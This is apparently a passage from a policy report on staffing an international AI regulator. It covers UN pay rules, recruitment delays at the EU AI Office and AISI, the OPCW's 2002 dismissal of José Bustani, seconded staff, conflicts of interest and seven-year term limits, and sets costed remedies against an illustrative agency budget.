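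Export controls can prevent inspectors on the same team from seeing the same files, even if they have all passed every other check. For most commercial technology, whether the United States requires a licence depends on an inspector's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. A Canadian inspector might be free to read a file while a Chinese colleague needed a licence, which the Commerce Department would probably refuse. Sharing the file with that colleague at the agency's headquarters could break the same rules. China has had its own export-control law since 2020 and could restrict American inspectors in return.

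The best solution would be a treaty exemption for inspectors on official duty, with domestic laws to put it into effect. Without one, the agency could have two inspectors from different permitted countries read a controlled file at the site, write separate findings and share only the result with their colleagues. That would protect the technology, but everyone else would have to trust the two inspectors.

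### Finding more candidates

The UN already holds competitions for citizens of states missing from its staff. Its young professionals programme invited people from 64 countries in 2022, including China, Japan and the United States. The 2021 exams in statistics and data science put 36 people on a list for future hiring, according to the United Nations, and the whole programme placed 78 people in 2022. These numbers are small for the UN, but 36 recruits in statistics and data science would be a lot for an agency of 400.

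Competitions can exclude people too. The UN's secretariat has proposed lowering the programme's age limit from 32 to 30. The African Group objected that people in some countries finish university and gain experience later, and the Assembly's budget advisers found too little evidence for the change, according to UN Transcripts. An AI regulator has no obvious need for an age limit.

A practical test would suit the agency better than an exam. The agency could give each applicant two days and a fixed amount of computing power to find a dangerous capability hidden in a model. The graders would see the work but not the applicant's name, university or nationality. Since nobody accredits AI evaluators yet, the agency would also learn more from this test than from most CVs. Applicants who had never had access to large models would start at a disadvantage, so the agency should publish practice tasks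 and provide computing time to people from poorer member countries.

Training posts help capable people who are not yet ready. The IAEA has long run a traineeship in nuclear safeguards for graduates from developing countries. Twenty trainees would cost the illustrative agency about $2.5 million a year at the UN's standard cost for junior professional staff, and donors could safely pay for this. The trainees should work beside inspectors and evaluators from the start. Putting them in outreach or administration would improve the agency's nationality figures without adding to its technical skills.

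These programmes take years to affect senior posts. In 2022 only a third of appointments to the UN's counted posts went to people from states that were unrepresented or below their range, and the Group of 77 wants the UN to report its progress against a target of 50 percent. The gains are also easy to lose, because people retire, change jobs or take leave. Seven states rose into their range that year, while another seven fell below it.

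Mixed-nationality teams can help sooner because the agency can form them from the staff it already has. For a nine-person inspection, it could allow at most two people of any nationality and nobody from the inspected or requesting state. The lead inspector and the person who writes the finding should come from different regions. If the agency could not fill a specialist's place under these rules, it could send the best available person and record the exception in the finding, so that the council would know before voting.

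## Pay and hiring speed against AI companies

A wide search for evaluators achieves little if the best candidates decline the job or take another while they wait. UN salaries are higher than many AI researchers probably assume, and after tax they exceed those at the national AI institutes. But they are far below pay at the leading AI companies when shares are included. Slow hiring is a separate problem. The EU's AI Office took more than a year to fill its two most important technical posts.

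### How the UN sets pay

Under the Noblemaire principle, UN pay has to match or beat that of the best-paying national civil service, so that the UN can attract people from every member state. The benchmark is currently the US federal government. The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) keeps UN net pay between 10 and 20 percent above the US level, after allowing for living costs. The margin was 17 percent in July 2026, according to ICSC (2026), and at that level the commission has to stop it rising further.

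The ICSC periodically checks whether another country pays its civil servants more than the United States does. It reported in its 2025 study that Austrian officials earned 25.6 percent less than American officials, and German officials 30 percent less. Staff representatives also wanted it to consider Switzerland and Singapore, but the study's rules on size and structure excluded both countries.

The principle suits an AI regulator poorly because it compares civil servants' pay only with that of other civil servants. Governments themselves struggle to hire AI researchers, so an offer 17 percent above what the US federal government pays is still not competitive. Pay also depends on grade, not profession, so a machine-learning engineer earns the same as a press officer of the same grade.

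A UN salary starts with a base amount set by the employee's grade and their step within that grade, which usually rises with service. The published net figure already excludes staff assessment, an internal UN tax, and most countries do not tax the salary again. The United States taxes its citizens' UN salaries, but the employer normally reimburses them for the tax.

The UN then adds a post adjustment, a percentage of base salary that is meant to give staff everywhere the same purchasing power as in New York. If rising prices in New York would push the margin above 17 percent, the commission reduces the adjustment there and cuts it proportionally elsewhere. *Impact of the review of the Post Adjustment of New York* (Pagan, 2026) reports that Vienna's adjustment for February 2026 was set at 56.3 percent of base salary instead of 59.6 percent. The difference cost a mid-career specialist about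 $3,100 a year.

Allowances depend on family and circumstances, and include 6 percent of net pay for a dependent spouse, help with school fees and rent, and relocation costs. Some will change in July 2027 if the General Assembly agrees. *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* (2026), from FICSA, a federation of staff associations, says the commission kept the grant for children at university, which had been at risk.

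### A specialist's pay in Geneva and Vienna

P-4 is a common grade for a specialist with seven or more years of experience. ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* gives a net base salary of $95,384 in 2026 for the sixth of its 13 steps. Balde (2026), in *Post adjustment classification memo for April 2026*, lists adjustments of 89.4 percent for Switzerland and 54.2 percent for Austria. The specialist's yearly pay is therefore:

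- Geneva: $95,384 × 1.894 = $180,657
- Vienna: $95,384 × 1.542 = $147,082

These sums are after tax but before pension and health insurance contributions. A dependent spouse would add about $10,800 to the Geneva sum. Someone who paid a third of their salary in tax would need to earn $271,000 to take home as much as the Geneva specialist.

The dollar figures also move with exchange rates. Switzerland's adjustment was 93.8 percent in February, and by April the same post cost about $4,200 a year less in dollars, although the employee's pay in francs had hardly changed. The dollar cost could just as easily rise next time, which is another reason for a regulator to collect part of its dues in the currency it spends, as the IAEA does.

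The outlook for UN pay is poor. The General Assembly asked the International Civil Service Commission to explore a lower margin over American pay. The commission wants until 2028 to report, and has recommended freezing net pay in New York until the end of that year. If prices there rose by 3 percent a year, two years of the freeze would cut purchasing power by nearly 6 percent, and the post adjustment would gradually pass the loss on to staff in other cities. The staff federation FICSA warned that this would damage morale. That warning is unlikely to sway governments that are cutting thousands of UN posts, and the same governments would approve an AI regulator's pay.

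### Institutes and companies

Gardhouse and colleagues collected base salaries for senior technical jobs in AI. The table sets them beside the UN figures.

| Employer | Yearly base pay | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, Brussels | $52,000–$109,000 | Before EU tax, exempt from national tax |
| AISI, London | $126,000–$175,000 | Before tax |
| METR, a private evaluation organisation | $200,000–$340,000 | Before tax |
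| AI companies' European offices | $241,000–$422,000, some above $724,000 | Before tax, excluding shares |
| UN, P-4 step 6, Vienna | $147,000 | After tax |
| UN, P-4 step 6, Geneva | $181,000 | After tax |

The company figures come from the salary websites Glassdoor and Levels.fyi and cover mainly London, Dublin and Munich, so they are approximate. The EU figures leave out allowances, such as the one some expatriates receive.

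Comparing take-home pay in a single city is fairer. In London, the UN's P-4 specialist would receive about $171,000. At current British rates of income tax and national insurance, the top of AISI's range leaves about $109,000, and the companies' main range leaves between $144,000 and $239,000. The UN specialist would take home 57 percent more than someone at the top of AISI's range, and about as much as someone on a fairly ordinary base salary at an AI company. The grades don't match exactly, but the gap with AISI is too large for that to explain all of it.

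With shares included, technical staff at the top AI companies can easily get packages worth more than $1 million a year, and a few get hundreds of millions, according to Transformer. A $1 million package taxed as income in London would leave about $546,000, more than three times the UN salary. This pay gap would matter most when the regulator hires people who have trained frontier models, and much less when it hires auditors or power engineers, who can't usually get such packages.

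### What went wrong at the EU AI Office

The AI Office has enforcement powers similar to those a global regulator would need, and it has been trying to hire since 2024. In late 2024 it had only about 85 staff, around 30 of whom worked on the AI Act, according to Voss, a German member of the European Parliament. By September 2025 it had more than 125 and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, but it missed that target. In 2026, some months before the office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission told the Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

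The safety unit, which deals with the most advanced models, has stayed small. The Commission counted more than 40 people there, most with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower number for late July. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for advanced models had asked for 100.

The EU AI Office's senior posts were the hardest to fill. Its safety unit had no head from the office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025, when Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported the appointment of an official with two decades in digital policy. The office advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024. By the following May it had received dozens of applications but appointed no one, according to Euronews (2025), and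 the post was still empty in December. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, had warned that the office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified adviser, and wanted the Commission to look outside its own staff. It eventually chose an Oxford professor. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* announced the appointment as enforcement was beginning, more than a year and a half after the post was advertised.

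Ordinary posts take less time to fill, but still several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) shows why the wait can be long. Applicants for about 40 contract posts had to register in the EU's general recruitment database and submit a separate form by 8 September 2026. The office keeps the forms and searches them when a post becomes vacant. The best matches may then have to take a multiple-choice test and attend an interview, and passing the test does not guarantee a job. The posts are spread over 2027 and depend on that year's budget, so a good candidate could wait more than a year. Successful candidates get a one-year contract, which the office can extend to a total of six years.

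Applicants must also be EU citizens and know two EU languages, which rules out most of the world's AI researchers. There is political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, though András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any written rule requires it. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface says that few Europeans have the right skills, and that those who do often leave for the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

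The office's salaries make it harder to hire in large numbers, but it has attracted some impressive people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its early safety staff came from Oxford, Google and AISI.

Staffing has improved in some ways since the critical reports of 2025. Both senior posts have been filled, and in June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 outside experts for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). But citizenship remains a condition, and the new contracts are short. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a *New York Times* investigation that found staffing and budget limits were still hampering enforcement.

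### Why AISI grew faster

AISI started in 2023 and took about two years to reach its staff of roughly 250. It hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Leung became AISI's vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Pay is one obvious reason for AISI's growth. AISI can exceed normal civil-service salaries, and the bottom of its senior technical pay range is higher than the top of the AI Office's. But the two also differ in other ways. AISI accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, and it is in London, where several AI companies have large offices. Its founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, compares it to a start-up within government. It also has priority access to national supercomputers, while Gardhouse and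 colleagues found no clear plan for how the AI Office would get computing power. It is therefore unclear how much of AISI's growth came from pay.

Neither the AI Office nor AISI appears to publish a turnover rate. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025, which shows that regulators compete with one another for staff. That competition is likely to grow, because Germany alone has proposed 100 posts for its national AI authority.

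The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests new models for the American government. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. Its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for rebuilding the government's expertise. Neither article gives evidence that low pay caused the center's problems. But a researcher who wants to publish, or to report a dangerous model without political interference, would have good reason to work elsewhere even if the center paid well.

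The UN's experience also suggests that high pay is not enough to attract staff. Its organisations have trouble attracting enough applicants from some countries, although they pay more than any national civil service in the commission's study. Staff said in a global survey that non-financial benefits had helped attract them. However, participants in the commission's 2025 discussions pointed out that UN jobs offer neither security nor a career path, which most governments offer in place of high pay. A regulator on a UN-style budget would have the same difficulty, but it could compensate with interesting work. If the illustrative agency had 80 leading technical specialists, its $40 million for computing would give each of them $500,000, and few university researchers have close to that much.

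### People leaving AI companies

The political mood inside AI companies may help a regulator recruit. In July 2026, a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter asking the US government for regulation (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A few prominent people had already left. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October, according to Digital Market Reports.

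Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, but if one signatory in 20 would accept a job at the regulator, that would be 50 people, more than half of the 80 specialists. Some would lack the right skills, and the geographical rules would limit how many Americans the agency could hire. There is also no global regulator to hire people who left in 2026, and by the time one exists, most will have settled into other work.

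Stock-market listings could affect recruitment more than any appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to list their shares, as Uuk's newsletter notes. Employees may stay until they can sell, but afterwards some will be rich enough to take a much lower salary for work they consider important. The regulator would need to check that the people it hired had sold their shares.

### What the remedies would cost

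The World Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that does economic research, compete with the UN for staff and have their own pay scales. After tax, the OECD pays 26.0 percent more than the UN and the World Bank pays 30.2 percent more, according to the ICSC's 2025 comparison. Some commissioners thought the comparison was of little use because the World Bank earns its own income, while the UN depends on members' dues. The illustrative agency would also depend on dues, so it would have to justify every increase to finance ministries.

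If the agency raised all 330 of its professional and senior staff to the World Bank's level, it would pay roughly $14 million more a year in Vienna or $17 million more in Geneva, assuming everyone was on the sixth step. A P-4 specialist in Geneva would gain about $55,000. Raises of that size would help keep good lawyers and managers but would hardly affect a researcher considering a million-dollar package, and much of the money would go to people the agency could hire anyway.

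A market supplement would direct the same money to the jobs for which the agency competes with AI companies. Paying 80 specialists an extra $200,000 a year each would cost $16 million, or 8 percent of the illustrative budget. The agency could afford this without raising more money, because its budget already allows about $28 million beyond UN staff rates. The remaining $12 million would have to cover recruitment, relocation and training. The agency might also owe tax refunds. If ten of the 80 were Americans who paid 35 percent tax on the supplement, refunding them would cost another $1.1 million.

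With the supplement, the London specialist would take home about $371,000, two-thirds of the take-home pay from a $1 million package. Half the supplement, $100,000, would lift them above the companies' main range of base salaries and would cost only $8 million for all 80. The agency could therefore start with $100,000 for most of the 80 and keep the full supplement for the few skills it could not otherwise find, such as testing frontier models for sabotage.

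Supplements would cause resentment. In Geneva, a P-4 specialist with the full $200,000 supplement would earn about $381,000, while an under-secretary-general, one of the UN's highest ranks, gets $328,000 before allowances. AISI has a similar imbalance in the British civil service, but the UN's pay rules don't allow supplements this large. The treaty should therefore let the regulator set its own pay, and the conference should limit the number of supplements and review them every year or two, since demand for a skill can rise or fall.

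Moving the specialists may be better value than paying them more. Employing 80 people at P-4 in London would cost only $1.9 million a year more than in Vienna, apart from rent, and many candidates already live there. San Francisco would cost about the same as London. But the evaluators would work far from the inspectors and lawyers who need their results, in a country where some of the companies they test are based.

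Short fellowships would suit people who want to contribute without giving up their careers. Twenty extra fellows for one year, at the agency's usual $250,000 plus the full supplement, would cost $9 million. If each spent the first two months on training and security checks, the agency would pay $45,000 for each month of useful work, compared with about $39,700 for a specialist on the same terms who stayed three years. The extra cost is modest, and fellows would bring up-to-date knowledge. They are a poor choice for work that depends on long experience, such as leading inspections. The agency would also have to monitor how much confidential material they saw before they returned to their old employers.

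| Remedy | Extra yearly cost | Share of the illustrative budget |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank pay for 330 staff | $14 million–$17 million | 7–8.5% |
| $200,000 supplement for 80 specialists | $16 million | 8% |
| 20 one-year fellows | $9 million | 4.5% |
| London instead of Vienna for 80 specialists | $1.9 million, plus rent | About 1% |
| Four more recruiters for direct hiring | $1 million | 0.5% |

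Direct hiring powers are the cheapest remedy in the table. They would let the head of model evaluation advertise a post, test the applicants and make an offer without using a general recruitment database or asking a committee of governments. If this cut the time to fill 80 posts from 12 months to three, the agency would gain 60 person-years of work in its first round of hiring. Speed matters especially in AI because a job description can go out of date before anyone fills the post. Models took about eight months to get through AISI's series of simulated networks, less than half the time the AI Office took to find a scientific adviser.

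Letting managers hire quickly could also let them favour friends, and in a small field many candidates will be former colleagues. The agency could require the anonymous practical test for every technical post and put someone from outside the department on each panel. It could begin security checks as soon as a candidate passed the test, and make a conditional offer within six weeks. A candidate with a rival offer would then at least know the salary and likely starting date before choosing.

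## Keeping staff independent and keeping them long enough

Specialists who join the regulator still have a nationality, a future career to consider and often a former employer who would take them back. Governments and companies can use any of these to influence the agency's findings. International organisations protect their staff with a legal duty of independence, immunity for official work, and contracts that nobody should be able to end for political reasons. That last protection failed at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in 2002, when member states dismissed the director-general under pressure from its largest contributor.

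### The duty to take no instructions

Under Article 100 of the United Nations Charter, staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Samir Sanbar, the former UN official, told Inter Press Service that he had sworn an oath in almost the same words. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids instructions from any outside "source", which is a better word for an AI regulator because it plainly covers companies as well as states.

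Staff can still talk to governments. An inspector can ask a ministry for records and correct a finding if the records show a mistake, but the ministry cannot decide the finding.

Members normally give staff immunity for what they say and do in their official work, so that a state can't prosecute an inspector for an unwelcome report. The immunity belongs to the organisation, which can waive it if, for example, an inspector takes a bribe. National courts usually can't hear cases against the organisation either. Ullrich told the Council of Europe in *Jurisdictional immunity of international organisations and rights of their staff* (2017) that this protects the organisation from interference but leaves staff unable to sue their employer in those courts. The European Court of Human Rights allows exceptions only when staff have no other reasonable way to protect their rights. Many organisations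 therefore let an international tribunal hear employment disputes.

Immunity only partly protects staff who come from the two AI superpowers. Their governments can still deny a returning official a promotion or question relatives who stayed at home.

### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997. In May 2000 the members renewed his term by acclamation, a year early, extending it to May 2005. By January 2002 the United States wanted him to leave the post.

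In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, the American representative, Mahley (2002), accused Bustani of deficit spending, poor financial information and disdain for the Executive Council. Bustani blamed the OPCW's money troubles on years of underfunding. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that Washington also objected to his offer of inspectors for Iraq. A former American official later told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Sun Journal, that Iraq was the deciding reason for John Bolton, the under-secretary of state who ran the campaign to remove Bustani. Bolton has always said the reason was incompetence, and he said so again in the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*.

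The United States first asked Brazil to arrange Bustani's departure, although he no longer worked for the Brazilian government. It then asked the Executive Council to pass a motion of no confidence in him, which got 17 of the 28 votes it needed. Finally, it called a special session of all the members, who dismissed him on 22 April 2002 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Dismissal required two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so a third of the OPCW's 145 members were enough. Another 15 states attended but could not vote because they were behind on their dues. Even if all 15 had voted against the motion, it would have passed.

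Money was part of the pressure. An OPCW official told Brugger that the United States had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed, and the Associated Press reported that the American delegation had suggested the same. In OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), Bustani said the American contribution for the year was €12 million, half of which had already been paid. He asked the members whether €6 million was too high a price for the organisation's independence.

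That was about 11 percent of the year's budget, which the other members could have covered. But the United States could have kept withholding money until his term ended, and at the same rate the OPCW would have lost €30 million by the end of 2004. Rigg, an OPCW official who resigned in protest, later wrote that the organisation had no significant reserves. After the vote, an American official indicated that the United States would speed up payment of what it still owed.

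Nobody can tell how many votes the money changed. According to Hansard (2002), the record of the British parliament, Britain supported the removal because Bustani had lost the confidence of much of the council. Bustani's own conduct also makes it harder to see him as a principled official who was bullied. Mahley said that Bustani privately offered to make an American "freely chosen by the United States" his deputy on 5 April, the same day he wrote to foreign ministers about his independence. If that is accurate, Bustani was offering Washington the kind of influence over staff that the convention forbids. A director-general fighting to keep their job can offer senior posts in return for support, so pressure on one person can spread to the staff below.

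### What the tribunal decided

Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, because the dismissal was a political decision and a director-general was not a staff member. The judges rejected both arguments in July 2003. They held that ending someone's appointment early is an administrative decision, even when the organisation's highest body does it for political reasons.

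The judges also found that the stated reasons for the dismissal were "extremely vague" and that Bustani had no procedural protection. They reasoned that a fixed term would not protect the head of an organisation if the members could end it whenever they liked. Dismissal for grave misconduct might be lawful, they said, but only if the accused could first defend themselves before an independent and impartial body. The judges did not need to rule on the alleged threat to withhold dues, so the judgment does not establish that it happened.

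The tribunal set the decision aside and awarded Bustani his lost pay up to May 2005, €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages and had not asked for his job back, according to the copy of the judgment in Migalhas' *Afastamento ilegal* (2003). The OPCW, not the United States, had to pay, so the judgment did little to deter a state from trying the same thing again.

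The ISIA draft has the same weakness as the OPCW's rules, because it lets the Executive Council recall the director-general. If a simple majority is enough, eight governments could remove a director-general who had just lowered a limit on AI training. A safer treaty would allow removal only if an independent panel found serious misconduct and two-thirds of all members then voted for it. That majority would have required 97 votes at the OPCW. The treaty should also state that the tribunal's jurisdiction covers the director-general. UNESCO put such a clause in its director-general's contract in 1999.

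Legal protection would still need to be backed by money. If the United States had paid half its dues to the illustrative agency and threatened to withhold the rest, the agency could lose $22 million that year. The $24 million reserve suggested earlier for late payments would cover that loss, so members could vote on the director-general without worrying about the next month's salaries, but it would not cover a second year.

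### Staff whom somebody else pays

A state can also influence an agency by lending it staff. In a secondment, a government or other employer lends an employee, who normally returns afterwards. When the lender also pays the salary, the UN calls the borrowed staff "gratis personnel". It divides them into two types (United Nations, 1997). Type I consists of interns, junior experts and technical advisers, and has caused little trouble. Type II includes military officers, investigators and others who do the organisation's main work.

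In October 1996 the UN had 442 type II staff, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 50th Meeting* (1997). The peacekeeping department had 141, the Iraq weapons inspectors 112, the war crimes tribunals 87 and the humanitarian department 64. Members had given the UN new tasks faster than new posts. The European Union said that the tribunals' prosecutors could not have achieved what they had without borrowed investigators and lawyers. The United States feared that ordinary recruitment would have filled the posts too late for some missions.

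States had their own reasons to lend staff. A lender learns how the organisation works, gets back an employee with useful experience, and may gain some influence. When the UN asked governments to nominate candidates for vacant staff posts, some replied that they would rather lend someone, so they clearly valued the arrangement for more than its convenience. Cuba accused lenders of using these people to infiltrate the secretariat and obtain sensitive information.

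Pakistan pointed out that 125 of the peacekeeping department's 143 military personnel were on loan. Poorer states could rarely afford to lend staff, and only one of the 63 borrowed staff at the tribunals came from the 132 members of the Group of 77. The United States defended the system but admitted that some UN employees reported to borrowed staff who were not subject to UN staff rules.

In September 1997 the members restricted the practice without a vote. The UN General Assembly's *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997) allows type II staff in only two situations: when the UN lacks a very specialised skill, or when a new task is urgent and the Assembly has not yet decided on its budget. The UN may not seek free staff to save money. Any it accepts must have the same duties as other staff, including the duties in Article 100.

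But a borrowed official who promises independence still depends on their home government for promotion. The inspectors in Iraq show why this matters. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM, the inspection body, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM that December, it required the new inspectors to be international civil servants bound by Article 100.

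Borrowing staff could also make states more willing to withhold their contributions to an AI regulator. Suppose the United States withheld its $44 million from the illustrative agency and instead lent it 20 evaluators, worth $5 million a year at the agency's usual staff cost. The United States would save $39 million and employ a quarter of the agency's 80 leading technical specialists. The agency should therefore refuse to borrow staff from any state in arrears, and should never put a borrowed official in charge of an inspection or a final test report.

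### Loans from AI companies

AI companies could offer the agency better evaluators than most governments could, and almost immediately. The offer would be tempting in the agency's first year, before it had its own tests or experienced staff.

But an engineer on loan from a company has a stake in nearly every important model. A harsh report on the employer's model could damage the engineer's career and the value of their shares, while a harsh report on a rival's model could help both. If the agency barred the engineer from testing any leading developer's model, they would have little frontier testing left to do.

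Borrowed engineers could still teach the agency's staff how large training runs work, build software for running tests, or help set up computers. These jobs don't require them to judge a model or see another company's secrets. The agency could publish each loan, limit it to six months and pay the salary itself. Twenty engineers for six months would cost $2.5 million at the usual rate. But many would have to take a large pay cut or let their employer make up the difference, which would again compromise their independence.

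Borrowing staff from universities is safer, because a professor on leave has a job to return to and most universities have less to gain from a particular test result. But many AI professors also consult for companies or receive research money from them, so the agency would have to ask about those ties.

### Shares, later jobs and secrets

Even permanent employees can have financial reasons to favour a company. The simplest rule is to bar everyone at the agency from owning shares in AI developers or chip companies. Ordinary index funds need an exception, because these companies make up so much of the world's stock markets that staff would otherwise struggle to save for retirement.

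The rule is expensive for the people the agency most wants. Suppose a researcher has $2 million of shares that cost almost nothing, and pays 25 percent tax on the gain. Selling them would bring an immediate tax bill of $500,000, more than two years of the $200,000 pay supplement discussed earlier. The researcher would probably have owed the tax eventually, but also gives up any later rise in the share price. The United States lets federal officials delay the tax when ethics rules force them to sell, and members could do the same for the regulator's staff. Because shares in a private company may have no buyer, the agency could allow a year to sell them, and until then keep the owner off cases involving that company or its competitors.

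Cooling-off periods deal with past and future employers. A new evaluator might have to wait two years before testing a former employer's models. A large team could easily work around this. If 40 of the illustrative agency's 80 specialists came from five companies in equal numbers, each company's models would be off limits to only eight people. The restriction would be much harder to manage in a rare speciality. If three of the agency's five sabotage evaluators had worked for the same developer, only two could test its models.

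Applicants would less readily accept a ban on joining an AI company after leaving the regulator. A one-year ban seems about right, because the agency would replace its hardest tests roughly every year and a former evaluator's knowledge of them would soon be outdated. But an unpaid ban would deter anyone without savings. If 11 of the 80 specialists left each year, paying each of them a full year's Geneva salary with the supplement would cost a little over $4 million a year. Six months' pay would halve the cost. The agency could also require staff to disclose job talks with a company and immediately stop working on its cases, which would cost almost nothing.

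Confidentiality obligations have to outlast any cooling-off period. The OPCW has a strict confidentiality policy because its inspections are intrusive. OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) explains that the policy must let states disclose enough to prove compliance while protecting what they disclose. Member states themselves can threaten this balance. In his 2002 speech, Bustani said one state had tried and failed to make him hand over a copy of every inspection report. Scher and colleagues' draft would give the United States and China that kind of access by right.

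The regulator's staff could learn secrets more dangerous than a company's training methods. Suppose an evaluator testing a model discovered a weakness in widely used cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. Their own government would want to know about it first, and so would criminals. If the weakness could be explained in a short mathematical argument, the evaluator would still remember it after leaving the agency. The agency would need to restrict such a finding to a few named people of different nationalities, and decide in advance whom to warn and in what order. Otherwise an employee who made such a discovery would have to choose between obeying Article 100 and doing what they saw as their duty to their country.

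Secrecy also makes the job less attractive to researchers, who build careers on published work. Someone who tests models for seven years and publishes nothing may find it hard to return to a university. The agency could review papers within a month and let staff publish general methods, though not the tests in use or the weaknesses they find. Publishing would help outsiders check the agency's work, but it would also show developers how the agency tests.

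### Seven-year limits at the OPCW and the IAEA

Some organisations try to prevent staff from becoming entrenched by limiting how long they can serve. The OPCW, which calls itself a "non-career organisation", advertised for a *Policy and Legal Coordination Officer* with an initial term of two years and a limit of seven years in total for professional staff. According to the *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023), the limit covers nearly all professional staff except those in language services, and does not apply to support staff.

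The IAEA's statute says the agency should keep its permanent staff to a minimum. New professionals are usually hired for three years and can normally stay for seven. The IAEA's *Professional staff* says the policy brings in fresh knowledge and lets member states benefit when their citizens return home with new expertise. The policy also opens posts to countries with few staff at the agency and makes it easier to part with people who perform badly.

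In practice the IAEA makes many exceptions. *Review of Management and Administration in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (Zhang and Inomata, 2012), a report by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, found that about 40 percent of professional staff had long-term contracts, which could continue until retirement. The share was 54 percent in the safeguards department, compared with 18 percent in the departments for nuclear energy, science, safety and technical cooperation. Fewer than 34 people, or 3.6 percent of professional staff, left because of the limit in 2011.

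Zhang and Inomata listed the drawbacks of the limit: disrupted work, weaker institutional memory, extra recruitment and training, low morale, and good candidates who never apply. They did not measure the lost knowledge, but they reported the IAEA's own estimate that employing two people for seven years each, instead of one person for 14, saves €76,000. That saving, about $90,000 per post, is less than the $125,000 that an extra six months of training would cost the illustrative agency. Most of the government representatives and IAEA officials they interviewed wanted to keep the policy, while most staff who answered their survey opposed it or wanted reform.

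The exceptions these organisations have made suggest that seven years is too short for an inspectorate, and they are stronger evidence than the list of drawbacks. The IAEA gives long-term contracts most often in the department that inspects. In 2022 the OPCW made a separate rule for rehiring inspectors, and a year later it let its director-general extend the service of up to ten people by as much as three years. In March 2025 it allowed up to 20 former staff at a time to return for another seven years, normally after a break of three (OPCW, 2025). It will review that change in 2027.

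The OPCW took years to agree even on these modest changes. Gordon and Ward Neiman, the ambassadors who led the talks, reported that some states opposed rehiring because it might further disadvantage under-represented regions. The concern is reasonable, since rehired staff will come from countries that have already had posts, and keeping one person longer leaves fewer openings for others.

### How many people would leave

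If all 400 staff of the illustrative agency served exactly seven years, 400 ÷ 7, or about 57, would leave every year. In reality some would leave sooner. Suppose a tenth of those who have not reached the limit leave at the end of each year. The average stay is then

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁶ = 5.2 years

and about 77 people leave each year: 41 because they reach the limit and 36 by choice. Without a limit, the same tenth leaving would mean 40 departures.

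An agency loses months of work each time someone leaves. The IAEA trains new inspectors for six months, according to its *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025). If every recruit to the illustrative agency needed as long, and each post stood empty for three months first, the agency would lose about 58 person-years of work annually to 77 departures. At any time, one post in seven would be empty or held by a trainee. Accountants and assistants would learn faster than inspectors, so this estimate is probably too high for the agency as a whole, but not for its technical divisions.

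If a new agency hired nearly all its staff in its first two years, nearly all who stayed would also reach the term limit within a two-year period, and the agency would lose most of its experience. It could avoid this by giving the first 400 staff terms of different lengths. If they were divided into seven equal groups with terms of four to ten years, and everyone hired later served seven years, about 57 people a year would reach the limit from the fourth year on.

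### Permanent, fixed-term or mixed staff

The usual argument for fixed terms, that expertise goes out of date, is stronger in AI than in most fields. An evaluator who joined in December 2019 and served seven years would have started before GPT-3 existed. After that long away from the companies, they might understand old models very well but be slow to see how a new one could cheat a test.

Inspection skills go out of date more slowly. A lead inspector who remembers how a state explained missing chips six years ago will notice when the explanation changes, and a treaty lawyer's knowledge of old disputes becomes more useful with time. When these people leave after seven years, it mostly hurts the regulator.

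Fixed terms also affect independence. Staff who have to leave need another job, and an evaluator's best offers may come from the companies they test. In 1997 the Group of 77 warned that replacing long-term staff with short-term staff would produce people loyal to their own governments. The IAEA presents the return of trained staff to their countries as a benefit, but it also means many of them have a home employer to please.

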